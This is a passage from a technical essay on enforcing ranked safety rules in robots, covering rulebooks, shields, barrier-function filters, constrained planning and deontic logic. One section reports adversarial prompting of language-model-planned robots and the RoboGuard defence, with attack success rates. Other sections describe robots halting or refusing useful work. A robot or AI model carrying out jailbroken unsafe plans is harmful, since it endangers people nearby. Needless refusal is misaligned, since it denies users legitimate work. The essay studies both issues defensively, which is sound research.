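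A similar problem arises when the robot has several tasks at once. If each new task goes at the bottom of the ranking, an urgent order given second ranks below a trivial one given first. The software can solve this by removing the older task and adding it again below the urgent one. This changes the user's earlier preferences but not those set by the law and the maker.

### Planning with gaps in the ranking

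A planner has to return one trajectory even if the rulebook does not rank several candidates against each other. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) restates a relevant result from a paper on planning algorithms for rulebooks by Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli, published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026. Engineers can refine any rulebook into a complete ranking that contradicts none of its preferences, and a trajectory that is optimal under the complete ranking is also optimal under the original rulebook. A trajectory is optimal if no available trajectory is strictly better. The result holds because any trajectory that is strictly better than another under the original rulebook is also strictly better under the complete ranking.

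This lets engineers use methods designed for strict orders, such as minimum-violation planning, but how they complete the ranking affects the result. Suppose the errand has another route, M, which passes the edge of the child's zone for 2 seconds and arrives 10 seconds late. If the engineers leave the distance rule and the deadline unranked against each other, routes A, B and M are all optimal. The robot takes B if they rank distance first and A if they rank the deadline first. It takes M if they give the two rules equal rank and merge them into a weighted sum, provided that a second near the child weighs between 5 and 10 times as much as a second of lateness. A weighted sum is therefore one way to complete a rulebook, and a maker can use it for rules that it is willing to trade against each other.

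Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn told Iowa State University that the framework identifies all the actions optimal under the ranked rules, which is especially useful after an accident. An investigator with the legal rulebook could check whether the robot's action was optimal under it, without knowing how the maker had filled the gaps. Wongpiromsarn also said that in tests the algorithms planned efficiently and outperformed standard methods in situations where those methods fail. The university's article gives no figures for the size of this advantage.

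The algorithms also restrict how engineers can measure violations. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, explains that the violation of a trajectory must equal the sum of the violations of its parts. Engineers can therefore use time near the child, because 2 seconds in the hallway and 2 in the kitchen make 4, but not the depth of the closest approach, because two intrusions of 10 cm don't make one of 20 cm. The condition lets a planner assemble a good route from good partial routes. When outcomes depend on chance, the algorithms can compare only expected violations.

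### A risk limit for each rule

Risk-aware rulebooks let the maker choose how to measure the risk of each rule. The robot can't know in advance how people will move, so it compares only its own planned movements. A plan τ can lead to different violations of a rule *r*, depending on what people do. A risk measure ρ converts this range of violations into one number, and the maker sets a threshold γ for the largest acceptable risk. The plan's score on the rule is then

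max(ρ(*r*, τ) − γ, 0).

A plan at or below the threshold scores zero, and any other plan scores its excess over the threshold. The rulebook then compares these scores in the usual way.

The risk measure can be the expected violation, the worst possible violation, or the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%, which engineers call the conditional value at risk. For example, a plan with a 2% chance of one second near a child has the same expected violation, 0.02 seconds, as a plan with a 1 in 3,000 chance of a full minute. But the average over the worst 1% of outcomes is 1 second for the first plan and 2 seconds for the second, and the worst cases are 1 second and 60 seconds. A maker could use the worst case for hitting people and the expected value for lateness.

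Fixed thresholds also remove the circle among routes P, Q and R, whose expected times near the child were 0, 0.015 and 0.030 seconds. With a threshold of 0.02, P and Q score zero and R scores 0.01. The robot takes Q because it is faster than P, and it still takes Q if someone closes a door along P. Wongpiromsarn proves that such circles can't occur in any risk-aware rulebook. But a threshold still has a sharp boundary, as fixed levels do.

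Wongpiromsarn applies the method to a car travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 m ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that one of them steps into the road whatever the car does. Some pedestrians would also cross if the car slowed down, because they would think it was letting them pass. The top rule measures a collision by the square of the impact speed:

| Plan | Chance that a pedestrian enters the road | Expected violation | Average of the worst 1% | Worst case |
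|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 0.1% | 0.225 | 22.5 | 225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed and move 1 m sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gently makes the impact less severe but ten times as likely. It is therefore worse than keeping speed if the top rule uses the expected violation, and better if the rule uses the worst case.

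Each of the four plans is optimal under some setting. With a limit of 0.3 on the expected violation, the car keeps its speed, because that plan is acceptable and breaks no other rule. With a limit of zero, only braking hard and moving sideways are acceptable. The car then brakes hard if the lane-keeping rule tolerates less than a metre of deviation, and otherwise moves sideways. With a limit of 200 on the worst-case violation and a lane tolerance of less than a metre, it slows down gently.

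Whoever sets the risk measures and thresholds can therefore influence the car as much as whoever ranks the rules. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a designer could take a rulebook from a regulator and add a measure and a threshold to each rule. But if the designer set the worst-case threshold for collisions at 225, all four plans would tie on the top rule and the car would keep its speed, even though the collision rule still ranked first. The theorem about permitted changes does not prevent this, because a new threshold changes the rule itself. To control the result, a regulator has to fix the measure and the threshold as well as the rank.

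The scores can also help a robot explain its choices. Wongpiromsarn proves that if a rejected plan scores better than an optimal one on some rule, the rejected plan must score worse on another rule that doesn't rank lower. After a late delivery, the robot could say that the direct route would have been 30 seconds faster but would have exceeded the limit on time near the child.

The algorithms for additive rules do not handle tail averages or worst cases, so Wongpiromsarn developed another method. It divides the possible plans into ranges, calculates the risk in the middle of each, and uses a known limit on how fast risk can change to bound the risk across the range. Suppose a robot can vary the width of its detour, and its risk changes by at most 0.1 seconds per metre. If the risk is 0.05 seconds in the middle of a 0.4 m range, it lies between 0.03 and 0.07 seconds throughout. If the threshold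 is 0.02 seconds and the software has already found an acceptable plan, it can discard the whole range. It then splits the remaining ranges and repeats the calculation.

The software can stop at any time and report, for each rule, a guaranteed limit on how far its plan could be from the best, which is useful for a robot with a deadline. But engineers need to know how fast the risk can change, which may be hard to establish when the risk depends on a child's behaviour. The number of ranges also grows quickly. Halving the range of each of ten settings produces 1,024 combinations.

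### Agreement with human judgement

To find out whether people agree with such rankings, Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules and wrote a violation measure for each. There are more than 10³⁵ possible orders for 19 rules, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. Rules that directly affect people's safety came first, and progress and passenger comfort came last. They then used a dataset of 92 traffic scenarios in which people had compared pairs of possible trajectories, and counted how often each method chose the trajectory that people preferred:

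| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Rulebook with a fixed ranking | 80.9% ± 1.8 |
| Same rulebook with tuned thresholds and other parameters | 81.8% ± 2.0 |
| Random forest trained on the preferences | 82.3% ± 2.4 |
| Logistic regression trained on the preferences | 79.1% ± 2.5 |
| Earlier rulebook combined with a decision tree | 78.4% ± 2.8 |

The rulebook with a fixed ranking used none of the preferences but did about as well as the trained models. The median annotator agreed with the group's preference only about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. The test provides less evidence about user tasks, because the dataset didn't allow Chang and colleagues to include rules for progress or comfort. As they note, adding these rules at the bottom of the ranking wouldn't have reduced the agreement, but that doesn't show that people want them there. In one of their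 examples, progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road for an ambulance on duty.

People also seem to want different rankings in different situations. When Chang and colleagues chose a separate ranking for each scenario, agreement rose to 86.0%. Some of this gain was inevitable, because they chose the rankings that best fitted people's preferences. But one informative change came in a scenario where several pedestrians were walking very close to a car. The original ranking favoured swerving to increase the distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the violation.

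A maker could account for this by splitting a rule by who causes the violation. Censi and colleagues did this for collisions in a planning test. A car travelling at 9.5 m/s detected two oncoming vehicles 12 m ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, and couldn't stop in time. With a single collision rule, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, so it wasn't at fault but the impact was faster.

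The maker of a home robot could rank "don't approach the child" above "don't let the child approach". The robot would then have less reason to hide in a storeroom from a child who might walk up to it, but it might also do too little to move out of her way.

Small changes to a rule's definition also affected the results. The fixed ranking's agreement fell from 81.0% to 78.9% when Chang and colleagues required only the car's centre, not its whole body, to be on the correct side of the road. When they changed how the software decides whether another vehicle is in front or to the side, only 23 choices changed, but a different rule determined the choice in 251 comparisons. So a robot could make the same choice as before but give its user a different reason. Adding up the clearance violations instead of taking the largest changed only six choices, which is encouraging for planning algorithms that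 need additive measures.

### Choices left to the implementer

One objection to rulebooks is that every gap in the ranking gives power to the engineers who write the planner. If the law doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance, the engineers decide whether a car squeezes past an obstacle or crosses the lane boundary. The user may not know there was a choice, and she can't make it through a task ranked at the bottom, for the same reason that path length couldn't decide between b and c.

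Censi and colleagues see an advantage in a partial ranking because it lets the implementer settle details that the people who wrote the specification don't care about. They cite the maxim "good specifications specify little". Censi and colleagues agree that the important priorities, especially those about safety and liability, should come from regulation and public debate rather than from engineers. Slutsky likewise hopes that companies will follow the same core rules but remain free to design their own robots' behaviour.

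This answers the objection only if regulators leave gaps on purpose. They may also leave them because they overlooked a conflict or couldn't agree. Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024), in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, acknowledge that the exact structure of the hierarchy for driving remains unknown. A rulebook at least makes the gaps easy to list. 200 rules form 19,900 pairs, which is too many for public debate. The dozen or so groups that Censi and colleagues propose form only about 66. A regulator could go through those one by one and require makers to publish how they ranked the pairs it left open.

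## Blocking forbidden actions while the robot runs

A ranking still lets the robot break a rule when every option breaks one. A maker may prefer limits that the software enforces at every step, even when breaking them would help the user's task. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed two kinds of limit for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the user's goal. A *dont-disturb* condition that is true at the start must stay true after every action. A *restore* condition may become false along the way, but the robot should make it true again by the end.

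Dont-disturb conditions rank above the user's goal, and restore conditions rank below it. If a user tells a software agent to free disk space and the agent can only do so by deleting valuable files, a dont-disturb condition protecting those files makes it refuse. If a restore condition covers a compressed file and the agent can only carry out an order by leaving that file uncompressed, it still carries out the order. A designer could therefore make "keep 0.5 m from the child" a dont-disturb condition and "close the drawers" a restore condition.

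### Four repairs to a plan

Before the planner adds an action, it compares the action's effects with every dont-disturb condition. If an effect could break one, the planner has four possible repairs. The examples from the errand are our own:

| Repair | When the planner can use it | In the errand |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The harmful effect was already true at the start | The child is already leaning on the parked robot, so setting off breaks nothing new |
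| Confront | The effect occurs only in certain circumstances, which the planner can prevent | Ask the child to leave the hallway before driving through it |
| Evade | The condition allows an alternative, which the planner can bring about | The rule permits passing close if an adult holds the child's hand, so ask an adult first |
| Refuse | None of the others works | Drop the hallway and look for another way |

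A refusal blocks only one action, so the planner keeps searching and can still find route B. It accepts the first plan that meets the conditions and reaches the goal, because finding the best plan might require examining every plan. The user could get a longer detour than necessary as a result.

Restore conditions have a similar weakness. The planner finds a way to reach the goal before it adds steps to clean up. If that method leaves a permanent mess, the planner doesn't go back to look for a tidier one.

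Dont-disturb conditions can never contradict each other because they forbid only new violations. But a condition that is false at the start gives no protection. If the child is 0.4 m from the robot when the order arrives, the distance rule is already broken, so the planner may bring the robot to within 0.1 m of her.

Weld and Etzioni assume that the planner has all the relevant information about the world, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. The last assumption fails if a child gets up. Later methods allow for chance and for people's movements, but each depends on its own assumptions.

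### Limits on the average violation

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the user's reward separate from the designer's costs. The software looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget *d*. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes this condition as

E[Σ γ^*t* *C*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)] ≤ *d*,

where *C* is the cost of one step and γ is a discount that makes later costs count for less.

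A limit on an average does not prohibit any action unless the limit is zero. Suppose the maker limits the robot's expected time near the child to 0.4 seconds per trip, counted without a discount. Route A puts the robot near the child for 4 seconds, and route B avoids the child entirely. A robot that takes route A with probability *p* spends an average of 4*p* seconds near the child, so it can set *p* as high as 0.1. Its average lateness then falls to 27 seconds, from 30 if it always took route B. The best policy within the limit is therefore to take route A at random one time in ten, and each of those trips puts the robot near the child for the full 4 seconds.

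The slack in a strict order had the same effect, but slack is measured from the safest available option. A budget is fixed, so it can be impossible to meet. When the child was running around the room, even the safest option put the robot near her for one second, which is more than the budget of 0.4.

Expected costs also average over starting situations. If a child sits in the hallway on one errand in ten, a robot can take route A and pass close to the child on every one of those errands, yet still meet its budget with an average of 0.4 seconds. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) identifies this averaging as a cause of failed safety guarantees. It adds that limiting a percentile instead of the mean does not solve this, because the result is still an average over trajectories.

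Discounting creates another loophole, because the robot could reduce its measured violation by waiting before it drives past the child. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, four seconds near her count as 3.9 if they start immediately but only 2.2 if they start a minute later.

The alternative is to limit the cost at every step of every run. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) does this by adding the highest cost so far to the robot's state and limiting that maximum. With a limit of zero, the robot may never take route A. Some of these methods satisfy the limit only after training, while others also satisfy it during training, which matters if the robot is learning in somebody's home.

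All these calculations depend on correct probabilities and reliable detection. If the model uses a 1% chance that the child gets up and the true figure is 5%, the average violation on route B will be five times the calculated value. If the sensors miss a breach, the robot incurs no penalty for it.

### Shields

A *shield* works out in advance which actions could lead to a breach, and blocks them while the robot runs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct one as follows:

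1. Engineers write the safety rule as one automaton and a rough model of the environment as another. The model has to allow everything that can really happen, though it may also allow things that never do.
2. Software combines the two into a game. At each turn the environment chooses what the robot observes, and the robot chooses an action. The robot loses if the rule is ever broken.
3. The software removes every state from which the environment could force a loss. The remaining states form the winning region.
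4. During operation, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the robot in the winning region.

Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between one and two litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and up to one litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states. The resulting shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow could fill the tank. The shield therefore intervenes several seconds before any sensor could detect an overflow.

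The shield can also act before the planner, by giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues let this replacement be any safe action that the engineers fixed in advance, which may have little to do with the task. If the planner chooses route A, which is unsafe, and the fixed replacement is to stay put, the robot makes no progress on the user's task, even though route B is open. They also offer a better version, in which the planner submits a ranked list and the shield takes the first safe entry. With the list "A, B, stay put", the robot takes route B.

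Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a breach. The proof does not require the replacement action to resemble the one the planner chose.

"Could" includes very unlikely events. If the model allows the child to get up, the robot must be able to win the game even if she does so at the worst moment. If she can also run faster than the robot, she can always catch it in a closed room. The winning region is then empty, so no shield can enforce "always stay 0.5 m from the child". The maker could instead require the robot to be stationary whenever a child is within 0.5 m. The robot can guarantee this on its own if it slows down early enough.

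The maker could also write a model in which the child stays seated. The shield would then block the hallway and allow route B, but its guarantee would end if she stood up. In the game, any event that contradicts the model counts as a win for the robot, so the software does not plan for it. The shield also relies on the sensors to identify the robot's state correctly.

A robot that learns with a shield cannot safely remove it later. Because the shield blocks all unsafe choices, the robot may never learn to avoid them. Even if the robot receives a penalty for each one, Alshiekh and colleagues do not guarantee that its final policy will be free of them.

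### Reducing a command's speed

Speeds and forces vary continuously, so a filter can let part of a command through instead of blocking it. For this purpose engineers use a *control barrier function* *h*, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined such functions with performance goals in an optimisation problem that a robot can solve repeatedly as it moves. In the version used as a filter, the planner proposes a command *u*₀, and the software finds the command *u* that

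minimises ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*).

Here *x* is the robot's state and *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes under the command. The constant α sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe region. At the edge *h* is zero, so the command may not reduce it. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses this linear form and notes that a robot starting in the safe region therefore stays there.

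For a robot driving straight at a seated child, let *h* = *d* − 0.5, where *d* is the distance between them in metres. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed *v*, so *ḣ* = −*v*. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes *v* ≤ *d* − 0.5. If the planner commands 0.8 m/s when the robot is 0.9 m from the child, the filter reduces this to 0.4 m/s. At 0.6 m the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at 1.3 m or more the filter leaves the 0.8 m/s command unchanged.

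With α = 2, the robot could keep its full 0.8 m/s at 0.9 m, but it would then have to decelerate at 1.6 m/s², twice as hard as from the same speed with α = 1. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) describe older filters that typically intervene only at the edge of a precomputed safe region, and add a setting that controls how strongly the filter intervenes. They also train a faster approximation for robots with little computing time, but their safety guarantee covers only the exact calculation.

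The calculation for the errand assumes that the child sits still. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) likewise gives the standard definition for a system without disturbances. If the child walks toward the robot at 0.3 m/s, the gap closes at 0.7 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s. To keep its guarantee, the filter must subtract her speed from the limit, which leaves the robot 0.1 m/s. The filter therefore needs a measurement of her speed or an upper bound on it.

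Sensor and motor errors shift the boundary. If the distance sensor always reads 0.1 m too high, the robot stops 0.4 m from the child and the filter doesn't detect the breach. The maker can correct for a known maximum error by enlarging the zone. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to robots whose motion differs from the model. In the errand, if the robot always moves 0.05 m/s faster toward the child than commanded, it settles 5 cm inside the zone, where the filter's command to reverse at 0.05 m/s cancels the error.

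### Rules written by a protected language model

Barrier functions need a formula for every rule, and nobody can write one in advance for each dangerous combination of objects in a home. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system for robots whose planner is a language model. RoboGuard uses a second language model to write the specific rules. The designer supplies general rules, such as "do not harm others", and a description of what the robot can do. The second model never receives the user's words, so nothing the user says can make it leave out a rule.

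As the robot explores, it builds a map of the places and objects around it. The protected model reads this map, reasons through each general rule and writes temporal-logic formulas about particular actions. For the errand, it might write "always not go to the hallway" because a child is sitting there. The software joins these formulas into one, φ_safe, and checks the planner's proposal:

1. Translate the proposed plan into a sequence of actions.
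2. Translate φ_safe into an automaton.
3. Feed the actions to the automaton one by one.
4. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, return the plan. Otherwise, return φ_safe.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation with 70 harmful requests in three kinds of environment. Under adversarial prompting, the robot carried out unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and in 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the adversary could see RoboGuard's internal state. On a physical wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped every unsafe plan. The robot completed all the safe tasks in both settings, with and without RoboGuard.

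When the protected model wrote formulas without the reasoning step, the share of unsafe plans in the office-building tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The remaining failures came from missing or inadequate formulas. To write an adequate formula, the model sometimes had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checking stage always produces a plan that satisfies φ_safe, but a plan can satisfy an inadequate formula and still be unsafe. The guarantee also depends on the map, because the model uses it to write the formulas. In one test the map at first contained no people, so the model wrote no rule about collisions until the robot had found somebody.

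Ravichandran and colleagues also claim that RoboGuard "maximally follows" the proposed plan while enforcing the safety rules. The published algorithm supports this only in a limited sense. It leaves a plan unchanged if every step is permitted, but if one step is forbidden, it discards the whole plan and returns φ_safe, which contains the safety rules and nothing about the user's task. If φ_safe consists only of prohibitions such as "always not go to the hallway", the robot can satisfy it by standing still just as well as by delivering by route B.

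RoboGuard's algorithm simplifies the planner by Tůmová and colleagues, which looks for the most valuable set of formulas that it can satisfy together. RoboGuard only chooses between the whole plan and the safety formula. By contrast, a barrier function keeps half of the commanded speed in the example above, and a shield with a ranked list moves on to the planner's second choice.

The perfect score on safe tasks doesn't show what happens to a legitimate task whose first plan breaks a rule, as in the errand. The experiments did not measure this, and the safe tasks included counting chairs and inspecting a plant, which conflict with no rule. A maker could improve the result by sending the rejected plan back to the planner with the formula it broke. The planner could then propose route B, which RoboGuard would accept.

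RoboGuard's formulas refer to named places and actions, so they can keep the robot out of the hallway but can't control its speed when it is 0.9 m from a child. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may not suit cases where the details of motion are critical. A maker could use a barrier function for those cases and RoboGuard for rules that depend on what objects and places mean.

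### No safe command left

A filter can only choose among commands that the motors can carry out. Suppose the child runs toward the robot at 1 m/s when they are 0.9 m apart. The limit on the robot's speed becomes 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.6 m/s or faster. If it can reverse at only 0.5 m/s, no command satisfies the condition. With α = 2 the limit would be −0.2 m/s, which the robot can manage, but at the edge of the zone it would still have to reverse at 1 m/s, whatever the value of α.

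Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study conflicts between safety conditions and motor limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For systems with linear equations of motion, they calculate where a permitted command exists and identify conflicts that no choice of gain can remove. An engineer can use this to check, before a robot is sold, whether it is too slow to follow its safety rule.

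Outside that region the optimisation has no solution, so the software needs another way to choose a command. Backing away at 0.5 m/s would be sensible because it keeps the violation as small as possible, as a strict order requires when every option breaks a rule. A filter that only reports an error and cuts the power would leave the robot in the child's path.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves the robot at least one action if the robot starts in the winning region and the model is correct. If the child does something the model excludes, this proof no longer applies either.

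### Halting short of the goal

A robot can also get stuck while safe commands remain. Suppose the user's chair is directly behind the child and the planner keeps commanding the robot to drive straight toward the chair. Starting 0.9 m from the child, the filtered robot gets within 2 cm of the edge of the zone in about three seconds, then creeps forward ever more slowly. The robot never delivers the item, although route B is open, because the filter modifies only the current command and doesn't look for another route.

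In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse these halting points, which they call undesired equilibria. In the simplest case, these points lie on the edge of the safe region, where the planner's command points straight into the forbidden region. Choosing a different barrier function or α doesn't move them. If the robot's state has two dimensions, such as its position on a floor, and the forbidden region is limited in size, the number of halting points is odd, so there is always at least one.

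Some halting points are harmless in practice. Around a single circular zone, a robot slightly to one side of the halting point keeps some sideways speed and slides around the child. But if the child is sitting next to a sofa, the two may form a pocket that traps the robot. Mestres and colleagues give an example of an irregular forbidden region for which every suitable planner produces a halting point that attracts nearby robots. They also show that filters can make a robot circle forever, as Speedy did around the selenium pool, though in two dimensions engineers can prevent this by tuning the filter.

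A timer is a simple remedy. If the robot makes no progress for a few seconds, the software can report the blocked route to the planner and request another. With a 60-second deadline, it should do this well before the robot stops completely.

### When stopping causes the harm

Stopping has its own consequences, though many designers treat it as the safe fallback. In the water tank, keeping the valve shut eventually lets the tank run dry, so the shield forces the valve open when the level is low. RoboGuard's instructions to its protected model include the rule that if the robot enters a place it must not obstruct, it must eventually leave. A robot that enters an emergency exit and then stops because its next plan fails would break that rule. The driverless car that stuttered in the middle of an intersection had the same problem.

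Engineers therefore have to check the fallback in every state where the robot might need it. A shield does this automatically if its model includes the dangers of stopping, because it then allows "stop" only when stopping keeps the robot in the winning region. If the robot is already blocking an exit, the shield has to move it out of the way, and it should have kept the robot from entering the exit if there was no guaranteed way to leave.

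It is harder to require a robot to prevent harm it did not cause. Weld and Etzioni consider extending their dont-disturb conditions to other people's actions, so that the robot would intervene when a user was about to hurt herself. They expect users to find this extremely annoying. They also warn that a robot with incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

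### The cost to the task

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), argue that filters that judge one action at a time are short-sighted. They build the restriction into planning instead, with software that looks for the policy with the highest task value among those that satisfy a moral principle. The software can therefore choose a detour before the robot meets an obstacle. If no policy satisfies the principle, they call the system unrealizable and advise the developer to reconsider its design.

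Svegliato and colleagues measured how much such restrictions reduce task value, which depends on travel time, in a simulated city where a car had to make three journeys. They compared an unrestricted car, which always drove 10 miles per hour above the speed limit, with cars under three kinds of restriction. The first kind forbade certain states. The second gave the car duties and limited the expected penalty for neglecting them. The third allowed the car to do only what a model driver had done in the same situation. The "price of morality" is the largest loss of task value from any starting state, expressed here as a percentage of the unrestricted car's value.

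| Restriction | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speeding | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| No speeding, and below the limit among many pedestrians | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, expected penalty up to 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, expected penalty up to 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties, expected penalty up to 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Model driver who is cautious | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
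| Cautious model driver who also avoids highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

Much of this loss comes from obeying the speed limit, because the comparison is with a car that always speeds. Slowing down for pedestrians adds another 7 or 8 percentage points. The figures in the last row vary far more between journeys. Avoiding highways, the school and the college nearly doubles the loss on the first journey and more than quadruples it on the second, but adds little on the third. Similarly, in the errand, keeping away from the child adds 30 seconds if route B is open, but prevents the delivery if somebody has locked the door.

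The duties interfere less with the car's task because they allow some violations. One duty is to drive carefully. Another is to drive smoothly, and it penalizes the car for driving slowly when there are few pedestrians, so the car can't satisfy both duties by driving slowly everywhere. But the tolerance applies to the expected penalty, so with a limit of 9, the car sometimes speeds on the first road, with a probability set by the software, just as the robot with a budget of 0.4 seconds occasionally takes route A.

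Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts to program the same requirements in two ways. The requirements allowed the car at most one minor violation per journey on average, such as speeding when there were few pedestrians, and never allowed it to speed among many. The experts took 45 minutes on average when they changed the reward function, and most of their policies either were too slow or broke the requirements. They took 24 minutes when they stated the duties and the tolerance separately, and all of those policies met the requirements. The sample is small, but the difference fits the trouble Neufeld and colleagues had finding weights by trial and error. Each of the successful policies committed exactly one violation on average. Violations save time, so a maker who sets a tolerance should expect the robot to use all of it.

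## Reasoning about conflicting duties and exceptions in logic

Rules written for people often include exceptions ("keep away from the child unless she is in danger") and instructions for after a breach ("if you must enter the zone, move slowly"). *Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission, seems a natural tool for a robot that has to reason with such rules, but its standard version fails when two duties conflict.

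### From two duties to every duty

Standard deontic logic writes O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, O*p* is true if *p* holds in every acceptable world, and the logic requires at least one such world. If no world satisfies both the maker's rule and the user's order, that requirement fails. Goble (2009), in *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'*, objects that the standard logic makes conflicts between norms impossible, though they are commonplace.

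Dropping the assumption doesn't solve the problem. Let *k* mean "keep away from the child" and *d* "deliver within 60 seconds", and let *x* be anything, such as "pour the tea on the carpet". The child is sitting on the direct route, so the robot can't do both *k* and *d*.

1. O*k*, because of the maker's rule.
2. O*d*, because of the user's order.
3. O(not *k*), from 2, because delivering on time means passing close to the child.
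4. O(*k* or *x*), from 1, because keeping away is enough to make "*k* or *x*" true.
5. O*x*, from 3 and 4, because the robot must do one of the two and must not do the first.

In some logics, two conflicting duties imply a duty to do anything at all, a problem logicians call *deontic explosion*. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) illustrates it by deriving a duty to throw Sam into a canal from conflicting duties to meet him for a drink and not to meet him. A robot that used such a logic would have a duty to do everything once two of its duties conflicted, so it would get no guidance from its rules.

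Each step is hard to reject on its own. Nair, in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, defends the fourth by pointing out that if drivers ought to stay below 50 miles per hour, they ought to stay below 100. For the fifth, he imagines a citizen, Smith, whose country requires him to fight or perform public service. Smith's religion forbids him to fight, so he ought to perform the service.

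Nair proves that no logic can allow both kinds of inference and avoid explosion if its conclusions can serve as premises for later steps and it is *monotonic*, meaning that new premises never remove old conclusions. He regards both properties as essential to logical proof but not to everyday reasoning, since people sensibly withdraw conclusions when they learn something new.

It also helps to record who imposed each duty, because software can then settle a conflict by ranking the people who imposed the duties. *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (2023) criticises the standard logic for treating two conflicting duties as one duty to do the impossible. Someone who has promised Jones to meet him and promised Smith not to meet Jones could keep either promise, though not both. Likewise, the maker requires the robot to keep away and the user requires it to be quick,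 but neither requires it to do both.

### Letting the weaker duty lapse

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) use such a ranking in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, where they consider a robot with conflicting duties to do φ and to do ψ. If the duty to do ψ is stronger, they add the conclusion P(not φ), meaning that the robot is permitted not to do φ. In the errand, the maker's rule is stronger, so the robot is permitted to deliver late.

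If the robot added this permission to the standard logic but kept the original duty, it would contradict itself, because "permitted not to deliver on time" means the same as "not obliged to deliver on time". It has to withdraw the duty, which a monotonic logic doesn't allow. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore have their software work out which duties the robot can obey in each situation and drop the rest, instead of trying to list valid inferences.

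A ranking can also have ties. In the logic of *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013), specific duties override more general ones, but an unresolvable conflict still implies every sentence in the language. For such cases, Kasenberg and Scheutz propose giving each norm a weight and having the robot obey, among norms of equal rank, the set of compatible norms with the largest total weight.

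Nair and Horty point out that an agent has to establish whether two actions are compatible before it weighs the reasons for them. Suppose the child is blocking the only fast route. If the robot first concluded that it ought to deliver on time and keep away from the child, and then applied the principle that "ought" implies "can", it would wrongly infer that some route lets it do both. The software therefore has to check for a conflict first, for example by searching for an accepted run.

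### An exception for danger

The philosopher John Horty developed a more detailed theory of ranked rules with exceptions in his book *Reasons as Defaults*. In his review, Thomason (2012) describes the book as mainly using the logic to inform philosophy, but we can apply the same reasoning to a robot. A *default* is a rule that normally holds and gives the robot a reason to act if its condition is true. The software finds the defaults whose conditions hold, then discards any that conflict with a higher-ranked default among them. If the remaining defaults are compatible, the robot ought to do what they require.

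The errand needs four defaults:

| Default | Condition | What it requires | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | A child is in danger | Go to her and help | 1 (highest) |
| Distance | A child is nearby | Stay 0.5 m away from her | 2 |
| Deadline | The user wants the item within 60 seconds | Deliver within 60 seconds | 3 |
| Delivery | The user wants the item | Deliver it | 3 |

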